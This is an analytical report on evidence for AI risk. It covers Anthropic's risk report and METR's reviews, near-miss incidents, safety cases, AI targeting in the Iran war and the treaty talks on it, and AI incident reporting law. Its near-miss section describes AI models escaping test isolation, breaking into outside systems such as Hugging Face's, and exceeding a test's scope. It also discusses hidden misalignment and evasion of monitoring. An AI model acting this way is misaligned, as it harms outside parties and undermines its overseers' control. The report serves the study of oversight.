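Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that their known misalignment should do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. In the worst case, the argument therefore depends heavily on such misalignment being absent. To support the claim that it is very unlikely, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to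 produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of the models themselves. It acknowledges that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also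 led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reader can consistently agree with a conclusion and reject the case for it. This report would not meet a regulator's requirement that Anthropic rule out dangerous misalignment. Critics would also fail if they had to show that a catastrophe was likely, and the models would then stay in use. The outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, as it did for the hospital robots with too few trips.

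Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. If the risk was low because the models were not capable enough, the reviewers' agreement that it was low also becomes less relevant with each more capable model.

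METR has also reached mixed conclusions about the danger that AI will speed up AI research so much that people cannot keep AI safe. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this claim. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

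### What a clean record with weaker models leaves out

One of Anthropic's supporting claims is that earlier models gave little sign of hidden, severe misalignment. Experience of this kind is worth less than it seems, because some harms require a model to get many things right in a row. Suppose, as an illustration, that a harmful plan takes 20 steps, that one mistake ruins it and that each step succeeds or fails independently:

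| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in 1 million |
| 80% | About 1 in 87 |
| 90% | About 1 in 8 |
| 99% | About 4 in 5 |

A developer could watch the first model try 100,000 times and probably never see it succeed. A later model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would succeed in about one attempt in eight. The first model's record, though accurate, would give no warning of this. Real plans allow second tries, which can make the change even more abrupt once a model learns to notice and correct its own mistakes.

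Good behaviour by a weak model is also hard to interpret. The model may have had no harmful aims, or it may have had them but planned too poorly to act on them. Monitoring that catches clumsy attempts to evade it may miss skilful ones.

Experience with older models is still useful to a developer if the new one is only slightly more capable and comes from similar training. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic considers its unreleased Model 2 a noticeable improvement on Claude Mythos 5 for many tasks, but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview, which arrived in April 2026 and was the first model that could automatically find large numbers of severe software flaws. A record with Mythos 5 is therefore a better guide to Model 2 than a record with the models before April was to Mythos Preview. A regulator could give past experience less weight when the jump in capability is bigger, though measuring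 the jump requires good tests of the new model.

### Near-misses

A near-miss is an event that could have caused severe harm but didn't, and several occurred in 2026. In one, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of models with reduced safeguards when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

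Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four tests, all built by the same contractor. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The models had some reason to think their targets were not real, so these cases are better evidence of careless containment than of bad intentions in the models.

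The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

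Nine in 43 is about 21 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 36 percent. This is the failure rate for one kind of challenge with the usual cyber safeguards switched off, so it is not an estimate for ordinary use. Anthropic's search eventually covered about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents, a much lower rate of one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts probably gave a model no opportunity to break into anything. The relevant exposure is the number of runs in which a model had a hacking task and could reach the internet, just as for Waymo's school bus fault it is the number of stopped buses.

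Anthropic's first search came closer to that. It covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It missed a batch of transcripts that belonged in the search, one of which contained the fourth incident. Staff discovered the omission while assembling transcripts to share with METR, so even preparing for an outside review improved the record. In the wider search, Claude itself read the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Using a model makes a search of this size possible, but a model and a person may each overlook things the other would flag as alarming.

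Near-misses are most useful for checking the premises of a safety case. A developer that argues "the model cannot leave its test environment" has to withdraw the claim after even one escape. A year without an escape supports the claim only if the model had the ability and opportunity to get out and somebody would have noticed if it did.

### Safety engineers object

Feakins and colleagues work on safety assurance, the discipline that developed safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. They argue that AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the practice. They complain that developers argue mainly about the release decision, and they also criticise the choice of harms. One influential framework counts a harm as catastrophic if it causes billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They note that such definitions can omit the psychological harm that a sycophantic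 model might do. A safety case limited to such catastrophes would not have covered the GPT-4o update.

They would have a developer first list the hazards, then remove those it can, reduce the others and record who accepts the remaining risk. This work would start before training and continue until the model is retired. It would also reveal conflicts between safeguards. In one of their examples, a developer that uses human feedback to train a model to refuse dangerous requests has to decide whether to accept more sycophancy as a side effect.

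One proposal for extreme harms is to apply a principle from British safety regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer keeps reducing a risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. This avoids multiplying a tiny, uncertain probability by an almost unlimited harm, which gives no usable answer. But it does not settle whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and a company that considers its race with rivals vital may be too quick to judge further safety measures impracticable. The proposal's worked example is a sketch based on published research, so it cannot show that the method would lead to better decisions about a real model.

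Lee and colleagues do not answer them directly, but they point out that developers discover a model's abilities only after training it. This suggests a limit to the older practice, because careful early decisions can't replace testing at the end. Both groups still want a safety case that developers keep updating, so they disagree less than their starting points imply.

Cotra (2026) raises a different doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. In her view, investigators first need to gather much more evidence by forming and testing hypotheses as scientists do. Feakins and colleagues respond to a similar objection from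 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt by saying that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. That is a fair description of a good safety case, but where no reliable measurement exists, even a well-organised argument lacks evidence it needs. Cotra is right that getting this evidence is more urgent than improving the format.

### Staged release and outside assessors

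OpenAI has since started making its own safety arguments earlier. In September 2026 it wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the scoring method described above. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. This partly answers the complaint that developers start arguing about safety only when the model is finished.

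In November OpenAI introduced safety cases, along with one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That time doesn't include how long it takes a person or system to notice the problem and give the order.

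Releasing a model in stages lets a developer build a record while the model has few users and is easy to withdraw. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. A stage helps only if the developer measures what could go wrong and has decided beforehand which results would stop the release. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o was also a stage, but OpenAI measured nothing in it that could have revealed the model's sycophancy.

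The risk from misalignment begins before a model is released. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's staff used the unreleased Model 2 heavily, including to write software and generate training data. METR (2026) therefore regards periodic assessments of a whole company as much more promising for this risk than the usual assessment of one model at release.

Such assessments require access. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce began evaluating models and safeguards from inside OpenAI in mid-November. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

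Giving assessors access does not guarantee that anyone else can check their work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so the assessment depended heavily on METR's judgement. The public was similarly unable to check the Pentagon's classified dud tests, but this time an outside body has seen the data. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

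## AI that selects targets in war

An army that uses AI to choose targets usually tests the system itself, decides whether it is lawful and investigates its own mistakes. Armies rarely give outside assessors the access that some AI companies now give them. For more than a decade governments have discussed rules for such weapons under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, where earlier talks on cluster munitions stalled. The main legal defence of these weapons is the one that defenders of cluster munitions used.

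An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without a person intervening. A decision-support system finds or ranks possible targets and leaves the decision to a person. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir makes for the US military, is a decision-support system. The rules under discussion deal only with autonomous weapons, so they would not cover Maven.

### The argument that machines could spare civilians

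The best-known case for autonomous weapons is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Arkin argues that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, even if not perfectly. A soldier who sees a figure move in a doorway may shoot for fear of being killed. A robot has no life to protect, so its commander can have it hold fire until the target is clear. It also has no anger or wish for revenge, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Arkin cites a US Army survey from Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. He also proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned shot against programmed rules and blocks any that would break them.

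The United States has claimed more modest benefits. Its 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, suggested that software could alert commanders to nearby civilians, predict the effects of a strike and guide weapons more accurately. The paper also listed self-destruct mechanisms, the feature that was supposed to make the M85 safe. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Given these safeguards, American officials see no need for a new treaty. Russia agrees. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia told a meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm.

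Much of this is plausible, but it describes what machines could do. An ethical governor with a rule against attacking schools will still approve an attack on a school if its data identify the building as a barracks. To test Arkin's claim, researchers would need to know how often machines and soldiers carry out wrongful attacks in comparable situations, and armies do not publish such figures. In 2013 Arkin himself supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, which would require an army that wants the weapon to prove that it meets them.

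### What critics have to prove under the UN formula

The UN expert group's 2023 conclusion, which forbids only weapons "incapable" of lawful use, puts the burden on critics instead.

A drone might recognise tanks reliably in open desert but often mistake tractors for tanks near villages. It would be capable of lawful use, because an army could confine it to the desert. Evidence that most of its attacks near villages killed farmers would count against those attacks, or against the commanders who ordered them, but the formula "capable of lawful use" would still allow the weapon.

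By the end of 2025 the group had drafted a stricter version, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), which keeps the formula but also prohibits using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. An army could then use the drone near villages only if it could predict what the drone would do there. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that a later draft added requirements that targeting functions be adequately predictable and reliable, and that states test them in realistic and varied conditions. Under those requirements, the army would have needed evidence for its prediction.

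The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development were removed because Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the measures still rest on a requirement that the weapons' anticipated effects "in different circumstances can be understood". But a government can more easily claim to understand its weapon if the rules do not include a reliability requirement.

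### Legal reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires more than the UN formula does. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit using the weapon or method "in some or all circumstances". A state that properly reviewed the imaginary drone would therefore approve it for the desert and rule it out near villages.

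Each state reviews its own weapons, usually through military or defence ministry lawyers who rely on engineers' test results. The Protocol prescribes no method, creates no outside reviewer and doesn't require states to publish anything. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (ICRC, 2006) found that only a small number of states were known to have a formal review procedure. In the ICRC's interpretation, reviewers judge a weapon by its normal, expected use and need not foresee every possible misuse. A review can therefore assume that users will behave as intended, which is often the weakest premise of a safe-use argument. Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare".

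Neither the United States nor Türkiye is a party to the Protocol, but the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record before the expert group adopted its report that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations, and that nothing in the report required anyone to share source code or training data.

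Article 36 suits an artillery shell better than software. A shell of the same design should behave much the same next year, but a retrained model may classify vehicles differently even if its name and hardware stay the same. Suppose an army retrains a targeting model every month and wants 95 percent confidence each time that it misidentifies fewer than 1 percent of objects. That takes 299 correct identifications in a row. Repeating the test in ten combinations of terrain and weather takes 2,990 for each update, or 35,880 a year. Engineers often can't tell from the change itself which updates will matter, so it is hard to save effort by testing only those. The enemy can also alter the system's performance without touching the software, for example by disguising its vehicles.

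The 2025 draft recommended a new legal review after any modification that significantly affects how a system identifies, selects or attacks targets. It also recommended preventing a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters through real-time learning. Peru asked the group in September 2026 to keep the part about modified systems, according to a United Nations transcript. After the report was adopted, France listed both points among the elements missing from it, and the United States acknowledged that the group had run out of time to agree on when and how states should review modifications.

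Even in the draft, most of the measures on reviews and testing were ones that states "should" take. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, wanted them to become legal obligations. Its statement *Box IV* (2026) called for removing a phrase that set these measures apart from states' legal obligations.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 showed how fast an army can attack with the help of AI. *Testing the Limits*, by Shoker, a former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, an international lawyer, reports that the United States credits its AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day. The paper also reports that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, helped identify and rank targets.

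If checking a target for civilians takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets a day would take more than 60 analysts working eight-hour shifts. If only 1 percent of the 13,000 targets were wrong, 130 strikes would be mistaken. The half hour and the 1 percent are assumptions, because the Pentagon has not published how long its staff spent on each target in Iran or its error rate there.

In one well-documented mistake, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab on the first day of the war. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Totals in other reports range from 150 to 175. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. President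 Donald Trump publicly blamed Iran while the American investigation was still under way.

The explanations come mostly from unnamed officials. Erfan summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review mentioned flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline goes further than this evidence, because the officials gave AI as one of several causes and the Pentagon had announced no such conclusion. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) adds that people had ignored warnings.

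Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), but this is hard to assess while the evidence is secret. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His statement suggests that a company may not learn how an army used its model, even after a disaster.

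The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had put off a related review of its intelligence. Members of Congress demanded the findings of the investigation on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek. The public therefore does not know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, what it displayed about the building or how long anyone spent checking.

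### Software, data, operator or command

Each explanation of the strike would leave different traces:

| Possible failure | Records that would help to establish it |
|---|---|
| Old data | The dates of the images and the target file, and who had to update them |
| Software | Maven's logs, including whether it suggested the site and whether it showed the age of its data |
| Operator | The time spent on the target, what was on the screen and any warning that someone raised |
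| Command | Orders about the pace of strikes, staffing levels and rules for rechecking old targets |

The US military and its contractors hold all of these records. Even a complete set might not reveal a single cause, because the failures can depend on one another. Old images do no harm if an analyst has time to compare them with new ones. Software that ranks targets quickly may work as intended and still lead to more mistakes if commanders use the time it saves to attack more targets instead of checking each one.

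Militaries have also bombed the wrong building without AI. In 1999 American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to catch such errors did not show the embassy at its new address. If the data on Minab were wrong in the same way, human analysts might have made the same mistake. An investigator who blamed AI would have to show that people working without it would probably have noticed the school.

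There is some reason to think more people would have helped. Shoker and Dorsey cite a Pentagon report that the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which advises forces on avoiding civilian harm, shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025. They also repeat reports that some Israeli soldiers in Gaza had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. At that rate, one person could approve the whole list in about 206 hours. A human would have made every final decision, but few of those checks could have caught a subtle mistake.

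Casualty totals can't settle the question either. The monitoring group Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days, or about 43 a day. Shoker and Dorsey compare the pace of the strikes with the opening of the Iraq war in 2003, when an average of 300 civilians reportedly died each day. The difference between those daily averages is poor evidence that AI targeting saves lives, because the invasion of Iraq included ground combat in and around cities. Dividing Airwars' total by the 13,000 targets wouldn't give a reliable number of deaths per target, because the total may include deaths from Israeli strikes and the targets are only the American ones.

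The Pentagon has legitimate secrets in such a case, including how good its satellites are. It had similar reasons for classifying its tests of cluster shells. But California could suspend Cruise's permits when the company left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its reports, whereas no outside regulator can suspend Maven. The Pentagon therefore holds the evidence and also decides what to do about it.

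### Certification before purchase and assessment after strikes

Shoker and Dorsey want to reverse the burden of proof by requiring states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law, rather than waiting for evidence of harm. They argue that the test has to include not only the model but also the data, the screen the operator sees, the chain of command and the speed at which people work. For example, an army could run an exercise at 1,000 targets a day, list a school as a barracks and count how many teams notice.

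The Pentagon's published evidence falls well short of that. The Pentagon reported that a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant had cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey object that nobody has independently verified the figure and that it measures speed, not accuracy.

An army has the most influence over a system's maker before it signs the contract. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute treats procurement as the stage when states specify how people will interact with a system, conduct legal reviews and check its quality. A buyer could also use the contract to secure full logs and the right to repeat the tests after every update.

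Under the 2025 draft, once a state has bought a system, it must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may involve violations of the law, report them and take "appropriate action". Shoker and Dorsey also call for independent auditors who can examine both the technology and the people using it. Assessments after strikes could then affect permission to use a system, but only if someone decides in advance which results would suspend that permission. A rule limited to possible violations would also miss many failures that should prompt a new review, such as honest mistakes based on old data, which may break no law.

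Commanders may answer that a suspension in the middle of a war could get their own soldiers killed. Shoker and Dorsey quote defence secretary Pete Hegseth as calling safety and legal practices "operational risks". The danger to soldiers is real, but a suspension need not cover every use of the software. After a strike like the one in Minab, an army could stop using it to propose buildings as targets and keep using it to track incoming missiles.

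### The treaty talks in November 2026

By September, 76 states had called for negotiations on a binding treaty. According to Human Rights Watch, 70 of them were among the 128 members of the Convention on Conventional Weapons. In November, Stop Killer Robots reported a higher count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the Convention requires consensus, so the majority could not start negotiations by itself.

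The Convention's review conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Løvold, who publishes with Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, traces the wording through the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). On Friday afternoon the text still included a proposal to negotiate a "framework protocol". By two in the morning the "framework protocol" had become "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the verb "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions, and both were gone by half past three.

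Supporters of a treaty gained a definition in September. In den Bosch recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. A government therefore can't avoid the label by calling a weapon that can attack by itself a mere aid to soldiers.

Just Security (2023) had already recommended moving the talks out of the Convention, as governments did when they negotiated the ban on cluster munitions, and suggested the UN General Assembly as one possible forum. South Africa, which wants a binding treaty, warned in September against moving the talks because it thinks separate forums would deepen divisions. India and South Korea also want to keep the major military powers involved. A treaty written elsewhere could have stronger rules, but it would probably not bind Russia or the United States.

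### Banning a weapon before it has a record

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons have no record comparable to the one that negotiators had when they banned cluster munitions, which included decades of casualties and a count of duds in Lebanon. Activists say drones that can strike targets by themselves have been used in a few places, according to ABC News, but such weapons are not yet widespread. Russia says it sees no convincing argument for preventive restrictions.

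The drawback of waiting for a record is that people have to die to create it, and it may never become public. If the Pentagon can withhold its findings about a strike that killed more than a hundred children, critics can't expect governments to publish error rates for autonomous drones. Armies are also harder to persuade to give up a weapon once they have built their plans around it. According to Al-Monitor (2026), In den Bosch warned in March that "we will be overtaken by technological developments".

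Governments have banned a weapon before any army used it widely. In 1995 they added a protocol to the same Convention prohibiting lasers designed to blind people permanently. The harm those lasers would do was clear without a failure rate, because blinding people was their purpose. Much of the case against autonomous weapons, however, concerns mistakes, and the record that would show how often they make them is missing. Arkin's supporters can add that an early ban might prevent armies from ever building the weapons that would spare civilians.

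The ICRC's proposal avoids part of this difficulty. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank remains a military target wherever it goes, whereas a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry families in the afternoon. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, because some of them may be wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire such weapons. These arguments depend less on a measured error rate, although an army could try to rebut the legal one with evidence that its weapon recognises surrender.

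Such a ban would be harder to verify than the one on cluster munitions. An inspector can count the bomblets in a shell, but a software update could turn a drone that attacks tanks into one that attacks people, with no visible change. For weapons that attack only military objects, the lack of a record is a better reason for a moratorium like the one Arkin supported than for a permanent ban. Such a moratorium would end when an army produced convincing tests.

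## How AI incident data are collected, and what they miss

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, whose staff detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, reports that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own models four days later. Without OpenAI's logs, the incident might have been recorded as an ordinary hack by unknown attackers.

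An event becomes incident data only if somebody notices it, connects it to an AI system and decides to write it down. Each way of collecting the data has its own blind spots:

| Source of data | Who sees the event | Who decides that it counts | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to report | The developer, or the organisation using the system | The company, applying a legal definition | Near-misses, and harm that nobody traces to the system |
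| Database built from news | Journalists and their sources | Editors or classifying software | Private, slow or routine harm |
| Complaints and lawsuits | The injured person or their family | The company, then perhaps a court | People who don't know AI was involved or can't afford to sue |
| System logs | Nobody, until someone searches them | Whoever designs the search | What happened to people afterwards |
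| Independent field study | Researchers | Researchers, by a rule they set in advance | Places and periods they did not study |

Only logs and field studies usually supply exposure as well, as the hospital records did in the Michigan sepsis study.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) puts the policy goal first among seven dimensions of a reporting system. A system built for one goal may serve another badly. For example, the federal crash-reporting order for cars is better for finding defects than for comparing fleets, and most of the new AI laws have the same limitation.

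### High-risk systems in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its main incident duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own names. High-risk systems include software for hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as safety components of some regulated products.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Some of the data may come from deployers, the organisations that use the system. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they occurred. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives that authority seven days to take appropriate measures. It also requires providers to tell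 the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) lists their duties as in force since 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include the ones that determine which systems are high-risk, so until those apply, it is hard to say who must report.

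The EU AI Act's duty to report incidents may never apply to older systems. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool from 2026 for years without the tool's provider ever having to report an incident.

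Preparations are also behind schedule. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73 by the summer of 2026, a year after the deadline. Only some countries had told the Commission which national body would be their contact point.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) leaves the provider to judge whether its system probably caused the harm, including indirectly, as when a wrong analysis of a scan leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Deployers that identify a serious incident must inform the provider within 24 hours. The draft includes harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes harm from users' "unexpected errors". This exclusion gives providers a reason not to report some cases in which people failed to use the product as its safety argument assumed.

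Article 73 would also cover most of the systems in the earlier cases only partly or not at all. Motor vehicles have their own rules. Makers of medical devices report injuries under device law, and report under Article 73 only breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Act does not apply to military systems.

### General-purpose models, California and New York

Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published a voluntary code of practice that sets deadlines for these reports. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks, and submits a final report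 analysing the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws deal mainly with catastrophic dangers from the largest models.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach affecting several countries | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | No duty to publish reports, which authorities treat as confidential |
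| EU, most capable general-purpose models | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No duty to publish reports, which the AI Office treats as confidential |
| California, SB 53 | Theft of a model's weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception by a model that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | Anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
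| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents similar to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by that office |

Whether an incident must be reported depends on how each set of rules defines it. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code, which would give OpenAI five days to report it after learning that its models were involved. California might not require a report. Because nobody was hurt, OpenAI would have to report the attack under California's law only if the models had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

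A suicide after long conversations with a chatbot would also fit the European code better than California's law, if the company thought it reasonably likely that its model had contributed. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident, so one death would not normally qualify even if there were strong evidence that the chatbot contributed to it.

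None of these rules requires a company to report how much people used the system, so the reports alone can't yield a failure rate.

### Databases built from news reports

Anyone can submit links to published accounts of harm or near-harm to the AI Incident Database, which is run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. Editors decide whether AI was involved and group accounts of the same event under one entry, so ten articles about one crash count as one incident.

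The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies more on automation for its AI Incidents Monitor. Software searches the news, groups articles about the same event and classifies them. The OECD calls an event an incident if it caused harm and a hazard if it could have. A count that includes both will be higher than a count of incidents alone.

Neither collection can include an event that no one has written about. The school bus violations in Austin and Atlanta made compelling footage, but there is nothing to film when a sepsis alarm fails to sound. The collections are also more likely to miss harm to people in countries with few reporters, or harm reported in languages that the editors or software cover poorly.

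A rise in entries is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose AI harms 1,000 people a year and newspapers cover 20 of the cases. If editors take more interest the next year and cover 60, the database will show three times as many incidents although no system has become more dangerous. Greater use of AI or an expansion of the news feed could also triple the count with no change in the failure rate. The count can also fall when a type of failure becomes so familiar that newspapers stop reporting it.

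Researchers can check for some of these effects. They can sort incidents by when they happened instead of when reports were published, which helps when one lawsuit prompts journalists to look up old cases. They can also follow outcomes that newspapers are unlikely to ignore, such as deaths in robotaxi crashes. Neither check corrects for growth in the use of AI.

### The May 2026 study of recorded incidents

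Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to find out whether companies were meeting their monitoring and reporting duties when their systems failed. They started with all 1,365 entries in a copy of the AI Incident Database and kept the 1,123 relevant incidents from 2020 to 2026. Removing malicious misuse and pure misinformation left 568, and two more rounds of review left 480.

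Software searched the reports and the database's labels for signs that companies had followed nine provisions from the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American risk framework. For example, it counted the word "recall" as evidence that a company had withdrawn a system.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires | 77.1% of 480 incidents |
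| No evidence of a serious-incident report under Article 73 | 82.9% of the incidents to which the researchers applied it |
| Some recall, suspension or removal of the system | 57.5% |
| Discovered by the organisation's own monitoring | 5.0% (24 incidents) |

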